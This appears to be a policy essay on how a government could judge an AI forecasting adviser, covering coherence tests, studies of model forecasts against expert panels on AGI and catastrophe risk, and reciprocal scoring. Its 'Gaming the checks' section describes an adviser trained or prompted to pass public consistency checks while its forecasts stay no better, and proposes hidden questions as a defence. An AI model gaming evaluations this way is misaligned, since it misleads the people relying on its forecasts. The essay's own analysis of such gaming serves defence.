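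Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, give another reason to suspect general ability. They studied models from five families that had been trained only to predict text. In separate conversations, they measured how likely a model considered two competing claims before and after it saw some evidence, and how strongly it thought the evidence favoured one of them. These measurements came closer to satisfying Bayes' theorem in larger and more capable models. The study didn't measure forecasting accuracy, but one would expect this result if coherence mostly grows with general ability.

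If so, a coherence test will separate weak models from strong ones, which a government can already do with ordinary benchmarks. It will be less useful for choosing between two strong advisers.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar repeated the comparison in September 2026 with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They picked two stocks for each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 "stock-days". Each of the 15 models read a stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and forecast the next day's return.

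The test divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below zero. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "the return is negative" or "the return is more than one standard deviation from zero". The models gave a probability for each event in a separate session, and a linear program calculated the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting at those probabilities.

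The bettor gained 0.002 from the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and about 0.2, almost a hundred times as much, from the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's 14 answers coherent would typically require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216. Even so, ranking the models by coherence and by Brier score gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

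The models also differed more clearly in coherence than in accuracy. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed in coherence by more than chance would easily explain, compared with 32 for accuracy. Coherence tests therefore have the advantage of needing less data to tell models apart. However, a large difference in coherence went with only a small difference in accuracy.

The task may explain much of the agreement between coherence and accuracy. Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, so a good forecaster can do little more than state how often they fall in each range. If returns followed a bell curve, someone who read all 14 probabilities off that curve would be perfectly coherent and average a Brier score of about 0.205. So on this task, coherence and accuracy both depend mainly on knowing the usual spread of returns.

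Arithmetic also guarantees part of the link between coherence and accuracy. Correcting an incoherent set of probabilities in the right way always lowers its total squared error, and here the same 14 probabilities determine both the coherence and accuracy scores. Such a correction would have lowered Mistral's Brier score by nearly 0.003 or more, whatever the markets did. That is at least a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models. Paleka and colleagues' comparison is less susceptible to this effect because it scored accuracy on the original questions, not on their negations and combinations.

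Some models' training data also extended beyond the end of 2025. A model that had memorized how a stock performed would be both accurate and coherent, which would strengthen the correlation even if the model had no forecasting skill.

Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that more coherent models tend to be more accurate on familiar kinds of question. Stock returns are very familiar, since each prompt supplied 60 earlier cases and the models' training data presumably contained many more. By contrast, there are no earlier cases of an intelligence explosion.

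### One model asked in different ways

A model's coherence depends heavily on how the questions are asked. In one of their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks at once and added events involving both, such as both returns being more than one standard deviation below zero. This raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's entire guaranteed profit in the main test.

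Adding events can only keep this profit the same or raise it, so another version of the test fixed the number of events. Each set had eight events, including four that involved both stocks. In the linked sets, those four joint events added up to one of the single-stock events, which created one more equation that the model's probabilities could violate. In the other sets, the joint events were spread out and did not add up to another event in the set. The profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar test that used two days instead of two stocks. A forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on many linked events, so an adviser that looks coherent on isolated questions may look less coherent on this one.

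Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added a short note in which the user mentioned, for example, having drunk coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. Most of these notes made the answers less coherent, and the largest effects increased incoherence about tenfold. In the most harmful note, the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%.

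Relevant information didn't always help. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to count the returns itself or giving it a real news headline about the company made them much less coherent.

Very little of the incoherence was random. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so averaging repeated answers helped only slightly. Asking about all 14 events in one message removed nearly all of the incoherence.

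Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with ForecastBench questions. They tested three models on 30 scenarios, ten each for the paraphrase rule, the consequence rule and the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must sum to 100%.

When the models answered in separate conversations, their answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one conversation to the next. The sample is small, but Andrews and Sarkar's experiment with all 14 events also supports this conclusion.

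If coherence itself made forecasts more accurate, the answers from a single conversation should have better Brier scores. These experiments measured the effect on coherence, so they don't show whether accuracy improves. Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking one model the same ForecastBench questions both ways and waiting for the questions to resolve. Until then, a government that asks for all four probabilities in one conversation may well get 0.21 for P(E), but it will have little reason to think that 0.21 is more accurate than 0.30.

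### Making one forecaster consistent

A more direct test is to make a forecaster consistent and see whether its accuracy improves, as Paleka and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. Their procedure takes a question, writes a related one (such as its negation), and asks the model for both probabilities. It then treats these as prices, works out where a bettor seeking a guaranteed profit would move them, and uses the original question's new price as the forecast. If the model gives an event 0.30 and its negation 0.50, the forecast for the event becomes about 0.40.

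The procedure can be run again on its own output. The table shows results on the news questions after four rounds, with inconsistency measured by guaranteed profit.

| Check used to adjust the forecasts | Inconsistency on that check | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 before, 0.004 after | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 before, 0.002 after | 0.026 | 0.175 |
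| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 and 0.001 after | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 before, 0.007 after | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The forecaster became more consistent on every check the researchers used, but its accuracy improved in only two of the four cases. Adjusting for negation made its forecasts worse and more than doubled its inconsistency on the conditional check. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the procedure doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

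This doesn't contradict the theorem that some coherent set of forecasts always beats an incoherent one, because the theorem concerns the total score for all the related questions, while the researchers scored only the original question. In the example, the event's probability moved from 0.30 to 0.40 and its negation's from 0.50 to 0.60. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error on the negation falls from 0.25 to 0.16, but the error on the event itself rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The total score improves, but the forecast for the original question gets worse. GPT-4o-mini's answers to negated questions were probably worse than its answers to the originals, so mixing the two made its forecasts for the original questions less accurate.

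The improvements may not be due to consistency either. Adjusting for paraphrase amounts to averaging the model's answers to several wordings of a question, and averaging often makes forecasts more accurate. Adjusting for expected evidence brings in related events that the model might otherwise have left out. To find out whether consistency itself improves accuracy, researchers would need to compare these forecasts with a plain average of the same number of answers, or with forecasts the model makes after being prompted to consider the related events.

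More encouragingly, the average over all ten checks in the table moved in the same direction as the Brier score in all four cases, although in one it barely changed. Broad consistency may therefore be informative even when consistency on a single targeted check isn't. Four variants of one small model are too few to settle this, but trying more would have been expensive. Using every check would take 49 calls to a language model per question, and four rounds of that would take nearly six million calls and cost about $2,500 per question.

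### Training for accuracy and training for coherence

Training a model offers another way to see whether its coherence and accuracy change together. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions from news reports. The training rewarded correct and well-calibrated answers but not consistency. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

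The researchers then ran the ten checks on questions that resolve by 2028. The paper's main text reports that inconsistency fell by 44% on the profit measure and 19% on the sampling measure. Its detailed results show drops of only 15% and 4%, and these smaller figures are the ones that match the results for the individual checks.

The training reduced inconsistency most on checks that had shown only a moderate or weak link with accuracy. By the profit measure, inconsistency fell by 75% on the "and" check and 67% on the consequence check, but by only 15% on the conditional check and 3% on the double conditional check. It rose by 46% on the negation check. So a model can become a clearly better forecaster while hardly improving on the checks that seemed to predict accuracy best.

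Dragonevskiy trained a model directly for coherence, using simple factual questions such as which of two mountains is higher. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Some runs rewarded only correct answers, while others also penalised the model for any profit a simulated bettor could make from its answers.

In the first four runs with the bettor, the median inconsistency on negation was 0.003, compared with 0.331 without the bettor. But average accuracy on new facts was 79% with the bettor and 86% without. One run became coherent and lost almost no accuracy, but the two that ended in uninformative answers did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons.

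With the extra penalty for poor calibration, inconsistency on negation over ten runs was nearly 200 times lower than without the bettor, and accuracy was 85% instead of 83%. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance, and the calibration penalty could also explain it, because that penalty rewards correct answers too. Training for coherence did no harm here, but it improved accuracy little, if at all.

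By contrast, the runs that rewarded only correct answers raised accuracy from 55% to 83%, but inconsistency across chains of comparisons rose more than fivefold, from a very low level. This is evidence against inferring accuracy from coherence within one model, although the questions were about facts rather than forecasts.

Matching a model's probabilities to outcomes doesn't necessarily make them coherent either. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a 2026 workshop paper by Matta, Naphade and Zou, introduces a benchmark called CoherenceBench. It reports that models that appeared well calibrated gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left these violations unchanged. In the same paper, a model penalised for exposure to Dutch books became more coherent than one trained on Brier scores, including on material unlike its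 training data.

Matta and colleagues describe calibration as unrelated to whether a model's answers behave like probabilities. That can be true even if Paleka and colleagues are right about Brier scores. A model can be well calibrated on the questions in a test and still give contradictory answers to related questions outside it. Calibration is also only part of what the Brier score measures. Matta and colleagues show that their training improves coherence, but that alone is no reason to expect more accurate forecasts.

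### Gaming the checks

The formulas for the checks are public, so a developer could train an adviser to pass them. The adviser could also use Paleka and colleagues' procedure before it replies, by writing related questions and adjusting its answers so that they agree. It would then look more consistent on the checks it was prepared for, but its forecast of E might be no better or even worse. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to exploit consistency as a training target.

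The obvious defence is to use checks the developer hasn't seen. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret and having an adversary search for checks the model is likely to fail. Dragonevskiy built a simple adversary that chose between sets of bets based on real logical relations and decoys based on false ones, without being told which were which. It learned to put about 75% of its stakes on the real sets, up from about half, and training against it nearly eliminated inconsistency on negation.

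A government could write its own questions about an intelligence explosion and keep them from the developer until the test. That would catch an adviser that had only memorised a few patterns, but not one that had become coherent in general without becoming more accurate, as Dragonevskiy's model apparently did. So the government should also ask whether the developer trained the adviser for coherence. If the developer did, correlations from models without such training are a poor guide to whether a good score indicates accuracy.

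### Questions that resolve in 2028

Paleka and colleagues also built a benchmark for questions too far in the future to score. A language model wrote 900 questions that resolve by the start of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The researchers used these to make 3,000 groups of related questions, 300 for each check. When it reasoned before answering, GPT-4o failed 66% of the conditional checks and 49% of the negation checks.

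The benchmark can rank forecasters now, and models can't have memorised the answers to its questions because none are known yet. Paleka and colleagues call it the best available proxy for long-term forecasting ability, but warn of many caveats. The main one is that the evidence linking consistency to accuracy comes from questions that resolved within months. When the 2028 questions resolve, anyone who has kept a model's answers can check whether consistency predicted accuracy over three years.

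Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day 2, 5 or 10 years away. The guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 for each date, more than three times as high as for the next day. This shows that researchers can measure coherence however far away the date is, but it is weak evidence about novel questions. Returns on a day in 2035 will probably have much the same spread as returns tomorrow, so the model could use the same knowledge for both.

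None of these studies gives evidence that coherence predicts accuracy on events without precedent. Calculating that correlation requires a set of such events that have already resolved. There is also reason to expect the link to be weaker there. On stock returns, a model errs mostly by misstating familiar frequencies, which tends to make its answers inconsistent. On E, the largest error may be a mistaken assumption about the speed of AI progress, which could bias all of the adviser's answers without making them inconsistent.

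The conditional checks may keep some of their value whatever the correlation between coherence and accuracy turns out to be on other subjects. To forecast E, an adviser has to judge how likely automation is and how much it would raise the chance of an explosion. If it can't combine these judgments consistently, that is a reason to distrust its 0.30.

Researchers could test models on questions closer to the government's with a backtest on the 2022 tournament on existential risk. Several older models would answer the tournament's resolved questions, along with their negations and combinations. If the more coherent models also had better Brier scores, that would be the first evidence that the link between coherence and accuracy holds for unfamiliar kinds of questions.

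## Comparing AI forecasts with expert panels

Many experts have given probabilities for what AI will do this century, so the government can also compare its adviser's answers with theirs.

Suppose a panel of AI researchers also gave E a 30% chance. The adviser might have weighed the same evidence and reached the same answer. Or it might have read the panel's report and repeated the number, in which case the agreement gives the government no evidence about how well the adviser forecasts.

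### What agreement is worth

An AI adviser's agreement with an expert panel is evidence of the adviser's accuracy only if the panel is accurate and the two make independent errors. Their errors are independent if, when one is wrong, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong too.

Suppose a panel and an adviser answer many yes-or-no questions about AI, with yes and no equally likely, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. So when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68).

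Now suppose that on half of the questions the adviser and the panel both take their answer from the same report, which is also right 80% of the time. On those questions they always agree, whether or not the report is right. Across all the questions, they agree on the right answer 72% of the time and on a wrong one 12% of the time, so their shared answers are right 86% of the time. If they took every answer from the report, that figure would be 80%, no better than asking the adviser alone. The figures are the same if the report is the panel's own survey and the adviser copies it.

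If an AI adviser has an 80% chance of being right and its errors are independent of the expert panel's, agreement from a panel that is right only half the time doesn't change that chance. If the experts tend to expect too little change and are right only 40% of the time, their agreement lowers it to 73%.

The government can check for copying by putting a survey's questions to the adviser before the organisers publish the results. A close match then can't come from those results, although the adviser may still have extrapolated from earlier surveys. Asking after publication with web search switched off is a weaker test, since the results may be in the adviser's training data.

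### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, surveyed a standing panel about AI ten times between June 2025 and July 2026. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the panel's 339 experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. They chose the experts for prominence, not for a record of accurate forecasts, because they wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The second survey included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

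Members give a probability for an event and their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates for a quantity. In the first survey, for example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. Members also explain their answers in writing, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

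Some questions require experts to predict the panel's opinions instead of events. In one, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for actual progress. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". Murphy and colleagues at first reported these shares as probabilities and later corrected the wording, since an expert who was certain of moderate progress could still expect 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid.

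### AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100

The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

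Members first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year this would happen if it did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050, and the superforecasters' were 80% and 2047.

The dates apply only to futures in which the panel agrees before 2100. Multiplying the probability attached to each date by 0.80 gives the overall probability, so the median expert's chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%.

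| Year | Chance by then, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because the product of two medians may not match any expert's view.

Anyone comparing an adviser with the panel also needs to know exactly what its members read. A footnote to the institute's post defines AGI differently, as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's summary of its fifth survey gives a very different account from the full report, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells the forecasts that survey respondents expected AI to overtake.

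The government's adviser gave a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028. AI research is one mainly non-physical occupation among many, and a system might master it before it could outperform lawyers and accountants. The chance that AI could do AI research by some date should therefore be roughly at least as high as the chance of AGI by then. The adviser's forecast doesn't flatly contradict the panel's, but it is far from the view of experts who give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039.

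The Forecasting Research Institute has come close to asking its panel about E. It designed its fourth survey around the idea that AI systems improving AI could cause an explosion of capabilities, but it asked about coding scores, hiring and company valuations. In its tenth and latest survey, it asked members to consider a future in which AI progress is rapid up to 2030. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in this future, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. So the median expert apparently either doesn't expect rapid progress to lead to an explosion or expects an explosion to raise growth surprisingly little.

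### Disagreement within the panel

A median can hide a lot of disagreement. The second survey asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous math problems, of which people had solved only one. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter said more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Across the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

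An older series of surveys of AI researchers shows an even wider spread. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, but the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 60%, according to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* An adviser could give almost any probability in that range and truthfully claim to agree with many experts.

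The differences between groups are smaller. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. The public expected slower change than the experts, forecasting that AI would assist 10% of work hours in 2030, compared with the experts' 18%. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts in the early surveys, but by the eighth survey they expected AGI a little sooner.

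It is tempting to treat this similarity as confirmation, since economists and computer scientists are trained so differently. They may also have read the same things. If any two of n people's errors have a correlation of ρ, and all their errors are equally large on average, the mean of their forecasts is only as accurate as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people with independent errors. With a correlation of just 0.1, 339 experts are worth fewer than ten independent ones.

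The work-hours question gives a small example of panel members sharing a source. All of them saw an estimate that AI already assisted 2% of work hours. The estimate came from an early draft of an economics paper, and the revised version implies about 4.1%. If the lower figure pulled forecasts down, it did so for the whole panel, and adding more experts who saw the same figure would not have corrected the bias.

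### How the panel's near-term forecasts have fared

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

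A reader of the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the four best models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, luck can easily double a score. But the panel was forecasting the best score by any model, and forecasters should have allowed for the fact that this makes a lucky result more likely.

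The eighth survey used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR estimates the longest software task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, METR added an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

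The experts' answers to two of the METR questions also imply an abrupt slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December requires about 1.2 doublings in eight months. The median expert then expected 8 hours only by 2030, another 1.2 doublings over the next three or four years. Progress could slow that abruptly, but a forecaster would need a reason to expect it. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028.

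*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He says that someone who expected the advances these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The conclusion supports Todd's own argument, made in March 2025, that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, although he reports that his forecasts also underestimated progress.

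Other forecasters did better on questions about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose median forecast was about right on a test of AI research engineering and one of advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two more. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend and that others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores.

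The Millennium Prize forecast may be the next to look too low. In 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance of success by 2027. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic said that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's report that the proof "seems to be solid". One success wouldn't show that 10% was unreasonable, but the forecast would have erred in the same direction as earlier ones.

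Between the first and eighth surveys, the experts' average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. A single upward revision doesn't indicate a fault, but if the revisions keep going up, the panel will be failing the expected evidence check, because it could have anticipated them.

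### Sixteen models and a survey of researchers

An early comparison of AI systems with experts shows that apparent agreement can mean little. In *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024), 16 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimated the chance of AGI by late 2030. Those models are now several generations old. To count as AGI, AI had to win a journalism prize under a human pen name, discover a surprising cancer treatment, and run a multinational company for a year with record profits.

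The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%. The paper's abstract and detailed results differ on the median (12.5% in the abstract, 12.25% in the results) and on which model gave the highest answer (GPT-4o in the abstract, pplx-70b-online in the results).

Davide and colleagues compare this median with a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which gave a 10% chance by 2027, and describe the two figures as aligned. But the researchers were asked a different question, about when machines could feasibly surpass people at all tasks if science continued to progress. The dates also differed. The survey gave a 50% chance by 2047, so its figure for 2030 must be above 10%, and would be about 16% if the chance rose steadily between 2027 and 2047.

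The models' prompt also supplied a 1% base rate for AGI by 2030, which may have lowered their forecasts. Ten models said they had used a Bayesian method, mostly to update that 1%. To get from 1% to 3%, a model has to treat the evidence as favouring AGI by about 3 to 1, and to get to 47.6%, by about 90 to 1. The median does not show how widely the models disagreed about the strength of the evidence.

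Davide and colleagues concede that judging the models against the experts "would not even be appropriate", because the instructions differed. They still looked for ways to weight the models that would bring the combined forecast closer to the experts'. Any resulting agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, because the researchers chose the weights to produce it.

Each model also scored all 16 forecasts, including its own, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as a clear rationale, relevant historical comparisons and a suitable statistical model. The average score was 4.2. The scores were fairly consistent across models overall, with a reliability of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But only nine of the 16 models placed the winning forecast in their top three, and one placed it 15th.

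The winner was pplx-70b-online, which gave the highest probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with 12.5%, almost exactly the median. None of the nine criteria measured whether the probability was likely to be right, so a model could earn high marks for any probability by writing a good essay.

### Four newer models and the risk of catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI systems' forecasts of catastrophic risks, having already put similar questions to its expert panel. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the median forecast of four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. A catastrophe here means an event in which AI directly causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity. The experts also answered for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks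 from AI* (2026) gives those answers.

| Catastrophe by | Four AI models | Experts | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models searched the web before answering. They could therefore have found the experts' figures, but they evidently didn't just repeat them, since their median for 2050 is three times the experts'. The four models still aren't necessarily independent of one another, because two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four can read the same web pages.

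The models' forecasts still differed. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. A government advised by Opus 5 would get a risk estimate slightly lower than the experts', while one advised by GPT-6 Astra would get an estimate nearly four times as high as the experts'.

### Mistakes that models and experts share

If AI systems and experts have both underestimated AI progress, their agreement on a low forecast is weak evidence that the forecast is right. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have done this every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

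People at the Forecasting Research Institute gave Astral Codex Ten two possible explanations for forecasters' many misses on AI capabilities. These capabilities tend to advance together, so the misses may amount to one piece of bad luck that won't necessarily continue. Or the usual method of starting from a historical rate and adjusting a little may work badly for AI, in which case forecasters who rely on it will keep making the same mistake. Under either explanation the errors aren't independent, and a model that learned the method from human forecasters would have the same problem.

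Researchers could test whether an AI adviser's errors are independent of an expert panel's by checking, on questions that have resolved, whether the two tend to miss in the same direction. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) provides early data for such a test on political questions, with forecasts from three AI companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, next to those of an expert panel. However, the experts answered only six of the main questions, and one company made its forecasts almost six weeks before the experts' deadline. Even a large sample of political questions wouldn't show whether the errors are independent on questions about AI.

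### When the adviser departs from the panel

An AI adviser that always matched the expert panel would be redundant, so the government should know how to interpret disagreements between them. Often the two simply answered different questions.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports on another panel, of 272 experts, run by researchers at MIT. Its members judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 0.3%. Most of this apparent gap comes from the definitions, because MIT's definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion in losses or grave damage to democracy. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, its median expert gave 62% by 2050 and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would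 happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The MIT panel still looks more worried, since it gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks separately.

If the questions do match, the next step is to find why the AI and expert forecasts differ. The table of catastrophe forecasts gives a rough indication. Even when the experts assumed rapid AI progress, their median risk for 2050 was 5%, below the four models' 6%. The models' higher figure might reflect an assumption of faster progress, but unless that assumption goes beyond the rapid scenario, the figure must also reflect a somewhat higher estimate of how dangerous advanced AI is at a given speed of progress.

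The adviser may also know something that the panel didn't. Experts who answered the METR questions in April had not seen the Mythos result from May. An adviser with newer evidence should be able to name it, and its forecasts should differ from the panel's mainly on the questions that evidence affects. A gap of the same size on every question about AI suggests a general bias instead. The institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten that a model instructed to adopt the outlook of people who expect AGI soon raises all its AI estimates without really working out the implications.

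The best evidence for choosing between the adviser and the panel would be the outcomes of earlier questions on which they disagreed. If the panel's forecast is 20%, the adviser's is 60%, and 60% is the true probability, the adviser's Brier score will be better by 0.16 on average. It takes about 24 independent questions of this kind for that advantage to be twice its standard error, and smaller disagreements take more. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 will soon supply some of these questions, but many of them are not independent because they depend on the speed of AI progress.

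### Whether to defer to the panel

An expert panel protects the government against a biased AI adviser. A developer could bias all of the adviser's answers and keep them coherent, but it would find it much harder to bias the answers of 339 people from universities, companies and research institutes. The panel's industry members have their own interests, but their forecasts hardly differ from everyone else's. Taking the median also keeps individual unusual forecasts from skewing the result, as it did in the 2022 tournament on existential risk.

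However, the panel has repeatedly underestimated AI in the short run, and it has no track record on AGI or catastrophe. Its members know that nobody will score most of their long-run answers in time to matter to them. The panel is also slow, since its answers on AGI date from a survey that closed in May.

The government could correct for the panel's known bias, much as Bright Line Watch adjusts its experts' forecasts for pessimism. That is reasonable for near-term questions about what AI can do, where the panel has mostly underestimated progress. An adviser that expects faster progress than the panel on such questions should be taken seriously. But if the misses all came from one piece of bad luck, the correction will overshoot. Nothing in the record shows that the experts' 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 is too low, because underestimating a programming score is a different mistake from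 underestimating a danger.

A government can also defer to the panel without planning around its median. The experts' answers imply about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, which could be reason enough to start preparing now. An official who remembers only the median year, 2050, may instead conclude that an emergency programme can wait.

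## Scoring forecasters by how well they predict one another

Reciprocal scoring is a way to score the members of an expert panel on long-run questions. It divides skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards them for predicting what the other group will say. The scores are available as soon as the forecasts are in, so a government could score answers about E in 2026 instead of waiting until 2030.

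The method belongs to a family called peer prediction, which goes back to a thought experiment that John Maynard Keynes published in 1936. In his beauty contest, people win by choosing the faces that most other entrants choose, so a sensible entrant ignores who is prettiest and predicts what the others will pick. Anyone who wants to use such a contest to find the truth has to explain why the entrants would settle on it.

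### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out the procedure:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records.
2. The organiser splits them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
3. Every member makes a forecast, after sharing evidence and arguing with teammates.
4. The organiser finds each team's median forecast.
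5. Each forecaster earns a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their own forecast and the other team's median.

Suppose the members of one team give E probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and the members of the other give 0.15, 0.25 and 0.30. The second team's median is 0.25, so whether or not E happens, the forecaster who said 0.40 has a penalty of (0.40 − 0.25)² = 0.0225, and the one who said 0.20 has a penalty of 0.0025.

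A forecaster can't see the other team's answers but knows that its members are skilled and are studying the same question. The best guess at their answers is therefore the answer the forecaster reaches by studying the question carefully. If everyone reasons this way, both teams do the research and report their honest estimates. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because nobody can gain by doing anything else.

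Unfortunately, there can be other equilibria. Suppose careful work on E leads to 0.20, but a well-known survey says 0.05.

| What everyone else says | Penalty for saying 0.20 | Penalty for saying 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0 |

If everyone expects the others to repeat the survey, a forecaster who does the work and reports the result loses money, and repeating the survey is also easier.

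Karger and colleagues illustrate this problem with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could say zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and any of these answers would win if all three gave it. Now suppose Anna always does the modelling, the others know somebody like her is taking part, and everyone expects anyone who does the modelling to reach the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling too.

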